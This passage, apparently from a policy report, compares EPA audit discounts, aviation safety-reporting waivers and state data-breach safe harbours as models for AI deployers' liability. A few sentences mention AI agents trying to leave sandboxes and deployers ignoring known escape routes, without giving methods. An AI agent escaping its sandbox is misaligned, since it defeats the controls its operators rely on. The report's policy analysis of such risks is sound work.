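The EPA Audit Policy deals with violations that inspectors might never find. EPA issued it in December 1995 and revised it in 2000. It divides a fine into two parts. One recovers the money the company saved by not complying, which EPA calls the economic benefit. The other, the gravity-based part, depends on how serious the violation was. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays none of the gravity-based part:

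- It found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system.
- It found it voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required.
- It told EPA in writing within 21 days.
- It came forward before the government or an outside plaintiff was likely to find the violation.
- It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any damage.
- It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
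- It had not had the same or a closely related violation at that site in the past three years, or a pattern of them across its sites in the past five.
- The violation caused no serious actual harm, created no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no earlier order or settlement.
- It cooperated with EPA.

If a company meets every condition except the first, for example because an employee noticed the problem by chance, EPA reduces the gravity-based part by 75%. In either case, EPA can still collect the economic benefit. It generally won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that comes forward, unless managers took part in the violation, concealed it or deliberately ignored it. It also avoids routinely asking companies for their audit reports, because such requests might discourage companies from writing them.

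In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) agree with Arlen and Kraakman that fines should depend on the effort a company puts into investigating itself. EPA's policy and proposals to protect AI audits resemble the composite regime in this respect.

The residual fine in Arlen and Kraakman's composite regime reflects the harm, whereas under EPA's version the company pays only what it saved. A company that skipped a $5,000 safety valve and reported it in time would owe $5,000, even if a leak would have done $1 million of damage. The exclusion for serious harm partly makes up for this, because the company can't count on the discount after an accident.

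### Which violations companies disclose

EHS Daily Advisor quotes EPA as saying that nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1995 and 2020, and that in fewer than a dozen cases it refused to reduce the penalty because of serious harm or imminent danger. One of those cases involved an evacuation and another an employee's death.

The low number of refusals could mean that companies catch problems before anyone gets hurt, but Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, suggest that companies mostly disclose minor violations. They compared the violations companies disclosed under the policy with those EPA found through ordinary enforcement, and concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. In an earlier version, Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) noted that the disclosed cases were more likely to concern reporting, such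 as a form a company had failed to file, than emissions. They also accepted that the policy seems to have encouraged some companies to audit themselves.

The policy's terms would produce this pattern. Suppose a factory saved $2,000 by not filing a report, and EPA would add a gravity-based fine of $30,000 if it found out. With a 10% chance of discovery, silence costs $3,200 on average and disclosure costs at most $2,000, so the factory discloses. Now suppose it saved $100,000 by not installing a filter, and the gravity-based fine would be $400,000. With the same 10% chance of discovery, silence costs $50,000 on average, while disclosure could cost $100,000 plus the price of the filter. The factory stays silent unless the chance of discovery is at least 20%.

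The second condition probably contributes too. The law requires many factories to measure their emissions, and a violation found through those measurements doesn't qualify for credit. If an AI law copied this condition and made logs compulsory, a deployer could no longer earn credit for what it found in them.

EPA's inspectors choose where to look and presumably prefer serious cases, so the violations they find aren't a fair sample of all violations. Disclosed violations could therefore be smaller than those in EPA's files and still be typical of what goes wrong in a factory.

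### What prompts a company to come forward

Researchers disagree about whether inspections encourage disclosure. Paul Stretesky's *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used the policy but whose violations came to light in the same period. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. Large companies were more likely to disclose than small ones, and reporting violations were again more common than emissions or permit violations. Stretesky concluded that regulators can do relatively little to increase self-policing.

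Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reached a different conclusion in 2008. Using data on individual facilities, they found that a facility was more likely to disclose violations if it had recently faced enforcement or if the law offered it immunity for what it reported. Their result fits the arithmetic above better, since a discount is worth more to a company that expects to be caught.

The choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement. Every company in Stretesky's control group had been caught violating the law, so most had probably dealt with inspectors. If inspections do prompt disclosure, a comparison with this group would tend to hide that effect.

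Sarah Stafford's *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, which examined hazardous-waste facilities, also found more disclosure where inspections were frequent. It found that facilities were less likely to be inspected after disclosing a violation. A facility might therefore report a minor violation, such as a late form, to reduce the chance that inspectors would find a more serious one.

### Whether disclosers then comply better

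In a second study, published in 2011, Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that disclosed violations. Those facilities went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter scrutiny seemed justified. If companies had disclosed mainly to get fewer inspections, their compliance should have stayed the same or got worse.

This is the best evidence for the policy, but it doesn't show that the discount caused the improvement, because a company that has just hired a competent environmental manager is likely both to disclose old violations and to have fewer new ones. Studies of auditing, as opposed to disclosure, have had mixed results. Khanna and Widyawati found better compliance with air pollution law among facilities of large American companies that audited themselves. Evans and colleagues found no significant long-run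 effect on compliance with hazardous-waste law among manufacturers in Michigan. The two studies covered different laws, companies and periods, so both may be right.

None of these studies measured what companies spent on controls, and EPA can't fill the gap. According to Stafford, the agency's only formal evaluation of the policy as of 2007 was a voluntary 1999 survey of a small number of companies that had used it, most of which reported a good experience. More recently, National Law Review reported that EPA's Inspector General had urged the agency to track how effective its electronic disclosure system was and to screen disclosures for crimes and imminent hazards.

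The Audit Policy has clearly changed what companies report and has probably led some of them to look harder for violations. There is some evidence that compliance improved afterwards, but no direct evidence that companies spent more. There is not even evidence of this quality for the Clean Water Act's higher fine. *CITGO* shows that a judge may give credit for spending on controls, but not that the prospect of credit led any company to spend.

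### The effect on the three deployers

If a statute fined deployers for each account their agents broke into, on the Clean Water Act's scale, a careful deployer whose controls failed would still owe something. For an incident affecting 10,000 accounts, it would pay $500,000 at Anadarko's rate, compared with a maximum of $11 million. That large discount for its controls would be at the judge's discretion, and the deployer could use its logs to help show that it deserved one.

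The careless deployer's maximum fine would be $11 million if a court found ordinary negligence and $43 million if it found gross negligence. It would therefore benefit from having at least some controls, even unfinished ones like CITGO's third tank. It would benefit most from acting on its alarms, since the court put BP in the higher grade because staff received a warning and ignored it. The malicious deployer would face the same $43 million maximum as a grossly negligent one, but the judge could set a fine closer to that maximum, and prosecutors could bring criminal charges.

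A policy like EPA's would not help any of the deployers after the break-in if the damage counted as serious harm. It would help a deployer that found an unlawful gap in its controls beforehand, such as an agent with access that a regulation forbade. The careful deployer is the most likely to find such a gap because it looks for them. The careless deployer might find the gap by chance and have the punitive part of its fine cut by 75%. The malicious deployer would get no protection from prosecution, since its managers would have already known about the gap.

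## Protection for reporting honest mistakes in aviation

Companies have used the EPA's discount mostly to report minor violations. Aviation regulators particularly want to hear about minor violations, because a pilot who flies too low without hitting anything may have found a hazard that will kill someone else. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects such reports from individuals, who gain some protection from punishment by sending them.

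On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

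### Why NASA receives the reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses pilots and can fine them or suspend their licences. When it set up a reporting programme in 1975, it recognised that people would not trust one run by the agency that punishes them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. It therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA began doing so in April 1976.

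The reporter's name goes on a strip at the top of the form, which NASA date-stamps and returns as a receipt without keeping a copy. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter to clear up a point. Staff then delete anything that could identify the people involved, add the most useful reports to a public database and destroy the originals. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X on pavement that pilots might have mistaken for part of the active airfield.

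Under the FAA's circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency will not ask NASA for reports or use them to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. The FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality. Arlen and Kraakman doubted that companies would trust the authorities to ignore what they had learned. The ASRS avoids that problem by keeping the information from the enforcer.

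### When the FAA waives a penalty

The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source, such as an air traffic controller. It can then find the pilot at fault, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
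- The pilot proves that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The stamped receipt proves the date, so the FAA doesn't need to see the report. It can check most of the other conditions against its own files. Only the first condition requires a judgement about the pilot's state of mind, and the FAA has to make that judgement only when it discovers the violation without using the report.

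A pilot who broke a rule on purpose can also file a report, so filing is weak evidence that the violation was an honest mistake. But the five-year condition stops a pilot from relying on the waiver repeatedly, and NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents with the reporter's identity attached.

The waiver also excludes some conduct that is not malicious. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), a federal appeals court ruled against a captain who had landed an airliner at the wrong airport. The court explained that a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude acts inadvertently if he misread his instruments, but not if he chose not to check them. By the same test, honest mistakes include an engineer's mistyping of an AI agent's permissions but not a manager's decision to leave permissions unchecked.

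Reporting an honest mistake is an easy choice for a pilot. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the FAA will notice a violation and suspend the pilot's licence for 60 days. A pilot who stays silent loses three days of flying on average. Filing a report takes little time and removes the suspension, without changing the chance that the FAA will notice the violation. A company that monitors the AI agents it deploys is in a worse position, because its records make it more likely to be held liable.

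Confidentiality could remove that disadvantage. If the law kept the deployer's records as confidential as NASA keeps its reports, monitoring in the earlier example would leave the chance of tracing an incident at 30% instead of raising it to 90%. At a fine of 333, monitoring would then cut the deployer's yearly cost from 20 to 15, so the deployer would monitor without a discount. But victims would lose the evidence they need to prove carelessness or malice. The ASRS is narrower, since it protects the pilot's report but not other evidence about the flight.

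### The airlines' own programmes

American Airlines set up the first Aviation Safety Action Program in 1994. By January 2009, 73 airlines had 172 of these programmes, covering pilots, mechanics and other staff. Employees report to the airline, and a committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA decides whether to accept the report. If the report is the only evidence of a violation, the FAA takes no action and the airline can't use it to discipline the employee. If other evidence exists, the FAA sends a warning or a letter of correction, and the airline may require more training.

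The committee must reject reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or "intentional disregard for safety". *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had never defined that last phrase and had given only two examples. In one, a mechanic knowingly used an unauthorised lubricant to avoid a delay.

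In January 2006, a mechanic in El Paso, Texas, died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots reported the accident within 24 hours, and the committee accepted it into the programme before the FAA knew the cause. The committee's FAA member had once flown for the pilots' airline. Another FAA inspector thought the pilots had operated the aircraft recklessly, but they received only letters of warning. The Inspector General wanted the programmes to exclude accidents, since investigators examine those anyway. The FAA disagreed, arguing that employees might be more candid in a protected report than in an interview with investigators.

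Four airlines' reporting programmes for pilots then stopped because of disputes over discipline. Delta's lapsed in December 2006, and those at American, Comair and US Airways in late 2008. Delta's pilots objected to being given extra flight tests after filing reports. American and its pilots' union couldn't agree on whether the airline could discipline a pilot when it had learned of an event independently of the pilot's report. The union said it would not accept any process that labelled its pilots "reckless", NBC DFW reported. By June 2009 all four airlines had restarted their programmes or were doing so, according to *Aviation Safety* (2010), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO.

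It is unclear how much the suspensions reduced reporting. The airlines held the data, confidentiality rules kept the Inspector General from seeing it, and the FAA had no national figures. Pilots could still report to NASA, but the FAA's waiver didn't protect them from their employers. AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) cites an estimate that about 98% of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. FAA officials told GAO that they would not otherwise discover 95% of what the programmes reveal. Both figures are estimates from supporters of the programmes.

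Lawsuits also threatened reporting. After a Comair crash in Kentucky killed 49 people in 2006, a federal judge upheld an order to release the airline's safety reports because Congress had never passed a law to keep them confidential. A regulator's promise not to punish doesn't stop victims from suing, and such lawsuits probably concern AI companies more than licence suspensions would.

### The European rule

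EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain other staff to report events that may pose a significant risk to safety. They have 72 hours to report, and their organisation then has another 72 hours to tell the authorities. Other events can be reported voluntarily.

Governments may not bring proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach that they know about only from a report, although national criminal law still applies. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report either. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct, or cases where someone seriously disregards an obvious risk and profoundly fails in their professional responsibility, causing foreseeable damage or seriously compromising safety.

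The European regulation therefore tolerates more carelessness from employees than the American waiver seems to. A pilot who chose not to check an instrument might keep the protection from an employer's penalties unless the lapse was extreme. It also doesn't require a clean record. But its protection from government proceedings doesn't apply if the authorities learn of the breach other than through the report, which is the situation the American waiver is meant for.

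### Whether the reports prevent accidents

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in all of 2023. The aviation news outlet AIN (2025) gives an average of 11,000 a month for 2025. By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA told GAO that the feedback it received indicated corrective action for about 60% of its alerts.

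The effect on accidents is much harder to measure, and NASA calls the number prevented "unknowable". Fatal accidents on commercial flights have become much rarer, but airlines also improved their training and installed systems that warn pilots of nearby terrain. Kierans and colleagues add that strict documentation standards for aircraft software let regulators audit it. The effects of the reports are hard to separate from those of other safety improvements, because NASA credits the ASRS with contributing to some of them, including collision-avoidance systems and the 1981 rule that bars crews from non-essential conversation at critical stages of a flight.

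There is also no obvious comparison group, because pilots of every kind can use the waiver. Private and other non-airline flying had 275 fatal accidents in 2008 despite the waiver, while the large scheduled airlines had none. These figures aren't accident rates, and the two kinds of flying differ in many ways, but they do suggest that reporting has limited value without an organisation that can act on what it learns, as an airline's training department can.

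The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. NASA says in *ASRS Database Online* that it doesn't verify the reports. When a charter-industry programme received fewer reports in 2025, its organisers said that better safety, the season or lower employee participation might explain the decline. The Inspector General also found the same altitude and checklist errors in airlines' reports quarter after quarter, so reporting a problem did not guarantee that anyone fixed it.

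### Which parts of the system would work for AI

The waiver protects people more than companies. It protects a pilot's licence, but engineers at AI companies have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear dismissal, so the European ban on penalties by employers would be more useful for them.

The FAA also has a programme under which airlines report their own violations. Congress held hearings on it in 2008 after Southwest Airlines reported missed inspections for cracks but kept flying the affected planes. Unlike a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude, a company can gain from a violation, for example by delaying a repair to save money. A waiver for companies would therefore need stricter conditions, such as proof that they had fixed the problem.

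The closest parallel to monitoring an AI agent is a programme in which airlines analyse data from their flight recorders and may share it with the FAA's contractor after removing identifying details. GAO found that only 36 airlines took part, compared with 73 in the Safety Action Programs. Among smaller airlines, 11 of 65 had an approved programme. Confidentiality removed one reason to avoid monitoring, but smaller airlines were still put off by the cost of the equipment, which they estimated at $12,000 for each new aircraft and up to $35,000 for an older one.

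The system also depends on an expert regulator. FAA inspectors know how aircraft work, though even they disagreed about El Paso. No American agency licenses AI deployers or has comparable inspectors for them. NIST, which has technical staff and no power to fine anyone, could perhaps take NASA's role, but deployers would have little reason to report unless another agency had penalties to waive.

AI best meets the condition of repetition. Many crews fly the same approach, so later crews can learn from one crew's near-miss. AI agents repeat tasks far more often, and logs can record when an agent tried and failed to leave its sandbox. But developers replace their models every few months, so a report about one model's behaviour may soon be out of date. Faults in sandboxes and permissions can outlast a model, so near-misses involving control infrastructure are more useful to share.

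Aviation has established standards for how far apart aircraft must stay, but AI companies have no agreed definition of a near-miss. The companies that disclosed AI incidents in 2026 had a lot of discretion over what to include. Hackers can also exploit a published description of a hole in a sandbox, a risk that aviation mostly avoids.

### The effect on the three deployers

If an AI law copied the American waiver, including its exclusion of accidents, none of the three deployers would be protected after causing $10 million of damage. Any benefit would have to come before an accident. An engineer at the careful deployer who noticed she had given an agent the wrong access could report it without fear of a penalty from the regulator. The careful deployer would also be the most likely to act on warnings from other companies, and one of those warnings might reveal the flaw in its own controls.

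The waiver would cover honest mistakes by the careless deployer's staff, but the company's decision to skip controls was deliberate and would not qualify under *Ferguson*. A confidential report about the missing controls wouldn't expose the company to a penalty, so the scheme would put little pressure on it to buy controls. If someone at the malicious deployer reported the planned attack, the agency receiving the report would send it to prosecutors without removing the names.

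## Safe harbours for security measures in data-breach law

When a hacker steals customer records, the customers usually sue the company that held them rather than the hacker, who may never be identified. The case then depends on what the company did to keep intruders out. A deployer would be in much the same position if a stranger took over its AI agent and used it to attack someone else. This makes data-breach law a closer parallel to AI misuse than pollution or aviation law, where the harm comes from the company's own operations. The parallel is weaker when an agent exceeds its instructions with no outsider involved.

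Because it is the hacker who intends the harm in a data breach, American lawmakers have mostly based companies' liability on the precautions they took. Many states excuse a company from telling customers about a theft if it had encrypted the stolen data. Some states give companies a defence in court if they follow a published security framework. Since 2021, the federal health department has also had to consider a company's security practices when it sets a fine.

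Companies' potential liability for data breaches has grown. Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the state laws, reports that data breaches in the United States rose from 1,278 in 2019 to 3,158 in 2024. In 2024 a Pennsylvania hospital network settled a breach lawsuit for $65 million, and the genetic testing company 23andMe settled one for $30 million.

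### Exemptions for encrypted data

A breach-notification law requires a company to tell customers when someone has taken their data. California's took effect in 2003, and all but eight states had one by the end of 2008. Many of these laws exempt encrypted data, which nobody can read without a key. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) lists 26 states with a blanket exemption, which applied even if the thief had the key. In another ten states, the exemption did not apply if the key was compromised.

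The exemption from notification is valuable only if disclosing a breach harms the company. Miller and Tucker cite an analysis of 225 security breaches, which found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of the announcement. But *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no fall in demand at the stores of Home Depot, the largest American home improvement retailer, after it disclosed a large breach. Investors may therefore punish a breach more than customers do, at least in home improvement retail.

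Miller and Tucker followed 4,325 American hospitals from 2005 to 2008 to see what the exemptions achieved. An industry survey recorded whether each hospital used encryption, and volunteers collected reports of data losses from the news and state records. In an average year, 1.9% of the hospitals had a publicised loss.

Comparing hospitals with and without encryption could mislead, because a hospital with more data to lose may be more likely both to encrypt it and to lose it. Miller and Tucker therefore looked at encryption that hospitals adopted because of the exemptions. When states passed laws with a blanket exemption, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38% to 52%. In states whose laws had no blanket exemption, it rose only from 50% to 54%. In states whose laws didn't apply to hospitals, the share rose by 7 or 8 percentage points with or without a blanket exemption. This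 suggests that hospitals covered by the laws were responding to the exemption.

Miller and Tucker estimate that the extra encryption made a hospital about 1.5 percentage points more likely to have a publicised data loss each year (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.9 points). They attribute the increase to fraud by employees and to lost equipment, though only the increase in fraud is statistically clear in the model that uses the exemptions.

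Encryption offers little protection against an employee who can open the records as part of the job. The mortgage company Countrywide advertised its encryption and access controls, but between 2006 and 2008 an employee downloaded the records of up to two million people to sell to mortgage brokers. Carelessness can also defeat encryption. In 2006 a thief stole a laptop with details of 28,400 patients from the car of a Detroit hospital nurse who had kept the username and password with the computer.

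Miller and Tucker speculate that staff take less care of a laptop if they think its data is safe, much as drivers may take more risks when they wear seat belts. Managers may also relax their controls over who can open the records. And hospitals that encrypted their data to earn a legal reward may have done so less thoroughly than those that wanted to protect the data.

The estimated effect is suspiciously large. About half the hospitals used encryption, so an increase of 1.5 percentage points implies that encryption more than doubled the chance of a publicised loss. The data includes only about 64 cases of fraud, and the survey didn't ask how much of its data each hospital encrypted. The study also counted losses rather than harm, and a lost laptop may harm nobody if its data is unreadable. It is safer to conclude that the exemptions increased the use of encryption, with no sign that they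 reduced fraud or equipment losses.

A blanket exemption can weaken other controls even if nobody becomes careless. Suppose that notifying patients of a breach costs a hospital 100. Each year there is a 6% chance that staff will lose a laptop, and a 4% chance that someone will copy records with a borrowed password. Better access controls would cost 1 a year and cut the second risk to 1%, saving the hospital an average of 3 a year in notification costs. But once the hospital has encrypted its records, a blanket exemption means that it needn't notify anyone in either case, so the access controls save it nothing in notification costs. If the law withdrew the exemption whenever a thief had the key or password, the access controls would still save 3.

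The federal rules on health records contain a similar exemption. Dark Reading's *Encryption Shortfalls Plague Healthcare Industry* quotes an industry expert who said that 35% to 40% of the breaches reported to the health department came from lost or stolen portable devices, and that hospitals wouldn't have had to report them if they had encrypted the data. The exemption makes sense for a laptop left on a train, but the resulting fall in reports is not evidence that insider theft has fallen.

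Researchers disagree about whether notification laws make companies more secure. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* compared states that passed their laws at different times and found that companies had significantly fewer breaches afterwards. Miller and Tucker found no significant effect on hospitals' publicised losses, although notification laws may also have made losses easier for the volunteers to find.

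Companies' spending may have depended on how strict the law was. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* finds that companies increased their cybersecurity investment if their state had a stricter notification law or if they faced a higher risk of a breach. At companies that didn't invest more, insiders made larger profits from selling shares after the laws passed.

### Ohio's defence and the states that followed

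In November 2018, Ohio began to reward a whole security programme instead of a single measure. Chapter 1354 of the Ohio Revised Code, *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, gives a company an affirmative defence to tort claims (claims for civil wrongs such as negligence) alleging that inadequate security led to a data breach. To qualify, the company must have created, maintained and complied with a written programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework.

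The listed frameworks include several from NIST, the controls published by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), and the international ISO 27000 standards. A hospital or bank can instead rely on the federal security rules for its industry. A company that follows the payment card industry's standard must also follow one of the general frameworks. The right scale for a programme depends on the company's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools.

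CWAG (2021), an association of state attorneys general, published a working group's conclusions on such laws. The group's members agreed that enforcement alone was unlikely to bring real change. They reasoned that because nobody can stop every attack, those who reasonably follow accepted security standards should get a safe harbour.

Other states have since offered different rewards on different conditions. The table draws on comparisons by two law firms, Quinn Emanuel and Crowell & Moring (*Reducing Your Exposure*, 2026).

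| State and year in force | What the company must do | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 2010 | Follow the payment card standard if it accepts cards; otherwise encrypt personal data that leaves its systems | No damages, unless gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused the breach |
| Ohio, 2018 | Follow a written programme based on a listed framework | A defence to tort claims |
| Utah, 2021 | Follow a listed framework or a reasonable programme of its own | A defence to claims about security, response and notification, unless it ignored a known threat |
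| Connecticut, 2021 | Follow a listed framework | No punitive damages, unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully |
| Iowa, 2023 | Follow a listed framework and spend at least its maximum probable loss | A defence to tort claims |
| Tennessee, 2024; Nebraska, 2025 | Nothing specific | No liability in class actions, unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully |
| Texas, 2025 | Have fewer than 250 employees and a programme suited to its size | No punitive damages |
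| Oklahoma, 2026 | Use "reasonable safeguards" and notify customers | No civil penalties, and a defence to claims under the state's breach-notification act |

(Lists of these states vary. National Law Review's *Incident Response Defenses* (2025) includes Oregon, for example.)

Some of these rewards are too small to justify much spending on security. Protection from punitive damages is worth little to a company that follows a security framework, because it would seldom owe them anyway. Connecticut denies even that protection to grossly negligent companies, which are the most likely to need it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* calls the Texas law the weakest of its kind.

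Iowa's safe harbour offers more protection but requires companies to spend too much to qualify. Quinn Emanuel calculates that a company expecting a probable loss of $5 million from a breach would have to spend at least $5 million on its security programme. If that is a yearly cost and the chance of a breach is 10% a year, the company would spend $5 million a year to avoid an expected annual loss of $500,000. The requirement also gives companies a reason to underestimate their maximum loss.

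Tennessee and Nebraska protect companies from data-breach class actions over ordinary carelessness, even if the companies have taken no particular security measures. Many people harmed by a breach lose too little to sue alone, so a protected company may pay almost nothing for such carelessness. It still has a reason to avoid gross negligence, but that requires far less care than following a security framework does.

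Ohio's version balances reward and effort better, but it gives companies no incentive to do more than the framework requires. Once a company qualifies for the defence, a further control won't reduce what it pays in tort, even if that control would prevent harm to customers worth three times its cost. Under strict liability, the company would buy the control.

Governors vetoed similar bills in Florida and West Virginia in 2024. According to Mondaq's *Florida's Renewed Push For Cyber Litigation Reform*, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, was concerned that consumers harmed by a breach could lose meaningful recourse. A revised Florida bill would require a company to show "substantial compliance" with a framework, not just the "substantial alignment" that the earlier bill required.

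A defence is also worth little where customers can't easily sue. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on how AI helps hackers attack poorly defended organisations, proposes defining negligent security by statute and giving people a right to sue if a company loses their data after failing to follow reasonable security practices. Both changes could make a safe harbour like Ohio's more effective, because companies would face more liability and know more clearly how to avoid it.

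### Whether the defences have changed anything

There is little record of courts applying these defences. Neither Quinn Emanuel nor Crowell & Moring cites a ruling that applied one, although Ohio's law had been in force for more than seven years when Crowell & Moring compared the statutes in April 2026.

This doesn't prove that the laws have no effect. Ohio's legislature expected its law to discourage some lawsuits and to help courts resolve others sooner, and a lawsuit that nobody files produces no ruling. Companies might also use the defence to negotiate cheaper settlements. But customers can avoid Ohio's defence by suing for breach of contract, and it doesn't protect a company from regulators. To use the defence in court, a company must also show how its security programme worked in practice, which could reveal embarrassing gaps.

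There appears to be no study of whether Ohio's law or any of its successors increased spending on security. Such a study would be difficult to design because companies rarely publish what they spend. Ohio's defence is also available to companies from other states that are sued in Ohio's courts, so comparing companies in Ohio with those in neighbouring states would miss part of the effect.

The closest evidence comes from laws against phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords or other private information. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Wang, Li, Leung and Yue, who compared the technology budgets of American companies between 2010 and 2017 as states passed such laws. Companies increased their security investment overall, but those operating in a single state showed a small, statistically insignificant decrease. Companies operating in several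 states also invested more in places without the laws. The study shows that a state law can affect security budgets, but it didn't test a legal defence for companies that follow a security framework.

### Credit from the health department

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy and security of health records. In January 2021, *Public Law 116-321* (U.S. Congress, 2021) required HHS to consider whether a hospital, insurer or contractor had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months. If so, HHS may reduce a fine, end an audit early or soften the terms of a settlement.

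The company chooses its practices from NIST's standards, federal guidance on health-sector security, or other programmes that federal rules recognise. It must "adequately" demonstrate that it used them, so it needs dated records. The 12-month condition stops a hospital from buying a security programme after a breach and claiming credit for it. HHS investigators were asking companies about these practices by August 2021, according to Holland & Knight's *Get Ready for HIPAA Questions on Your Recognized Security Practices* (2021).

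However, HHS only has to consider these practices, and the law sets no minimum discount. It also forbids HHS to raise fines or lengthen audits because a company lacks them, so the whole incentive must come from discounts on existing fines.

In the earlier example with a uniform fine of 100, the deployer expected to pay 6 a year without monitoring and 13.8 with it. If the regulator couldn't raise the fine for deployers that didn't monitor, it would have to cut the fine for those that did by more than 72% to make monitoring worthwhile. Even a complete waiver wouldn't be enough if the deployer expected to receive it only half the time, because the deployer would still expect to pay 8.4 a year with monitoring. A discretionary discount might persuade a hospital to document security work it already does, but is unlikely to persuade it to do much more.

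### Naming a measure, naming a framework or judging reasonableness

A law that names a specific security measure is the easiest to follow. A hospital and a judge can both check whether the hospital encrypts its laptops. But the legislature chooses the measure once, and attackers can then look for another way in. The measure can also become obsolete or meaningless. Miller and Tucker note security experts' complaints that companies could satisfy some encryption exemptions with a trivial algorithm.

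A law that names a security framework leaves the updating to specialists. Companies have one year to adopt each revision in Ohio and six months in Connecticut. Frameworks go out of date more slowly than single measures because much of their content covers processes, such as finding and fixing weaknesses, that remain useful as attacks change. They also tend to include monitoring, which an encryption exemption does not encourage. But a company can keep Ohio's defence for months after its rivals have learned that the old version of a framework misses a new kind of attack.

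That delay now matters more. In November 2026 Alan Butler, who runs the American privacy group EPIC, wrote in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* that AI systems had driven an alarming rise in the discovery of security flaws over the previous six months. Butler was arguing against a Senate proposal to limit liability, but his point also counts against any safe harbour that takes a year to catch up.

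A reasonableness standard avoids the delay, because a court can ask what a sensible company would have done on the day of the attack. But companies have to guess the court's answer in advance, and Calfee and Craswell showed that this can lead them to buy too much security, too little, or the kind that looks best in court. Small companies without lawyers or security staff have the most trouble guessing.

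Texas tries to help small companies by scaling the conditions to their size. Those with fewer than 20 employees need basic measures such as password policies and staff training, while those with 100 or more must follow a full framework, according to Spencer Fane's *Texas Cybersecurity Safe Harbor for Small and Mid-Sized Businesses*. But Shook, Hardy & Bacon complain that the law doesn't spell out what companies with fewer than 100 employees must do.

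Utah's combination would probably suit AI agents best. A company can rely on a framework for most of its decisions, but it loses the defence if it knew of a specific threat and did nothing. A deployer that ignored a newly discovered way for its agent to escape the sandbox couldn't defend itself by showing that it had followed last year's standard. Companies might therefore prefer not to learn about threats, so a safe harbour for AI should also require monitoring.

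AI companies have fewer established frameworks to follow than companies protecting data do, though Texas's AI law already accepts following NIST's AI risk framework as a defence. A statute that named a particular type of sandbox would probably become outdated faster than the encryption exemptions did, because developers replace their models so often. If it exempted any deployer with such a sandbox, it would also do nothing about an engineer who misused an agent from inside the company.

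### The effect on the three deployers

If an AI law copied Ohio's defence, the careful deployer would owe nothing for the $10 million of damage and the victim would bear the loss, provided the deployer's controls followed a listed framework and it had complied with its own written programme. It would need its logs to prove that staff had followed the programme. The deployer should owe nothing under ordinary negligence law either, so the defence would mainly give it certainty and perhaps a shorter lawsuit.

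The careless deployer skipped the controls, so it would have no defence in Ohio and would owe the full $10 million. A law that rewarded a single measure would let it buy that measure and neglect the rest. Under a law like Tennessee's, the result would depend on the number of victims. A single company that suffered all the damage could sue for the full amount, but if 100,000 people lost $100 each, few would sue alone, and the careless deployer would pay little unless a court found gross negligence.

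Ohio's law doesn't mention malice, but its defence covers only claims that a company failed to take reasonable security measures. A victim who accused the malicious deployer of attacking on purpose would be making a different claim, so even a flawless security programme wouldn't be a defence. Nevada, Tennessee and Nebraska explicitly deny protection to companies that cause a breach deliberately.

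## Capped liability for nuclear power and anti-terrorism technology

Ohio's defence rewards companies for precautions they chose themselves. For nuclear power, Congress instead capped what reactor owners can owe after an accident, made them buy insurance, and left most decisions about precautions to a regulator. If liability were the main reason companies spend on safety, this arrangement should have made operators careless.

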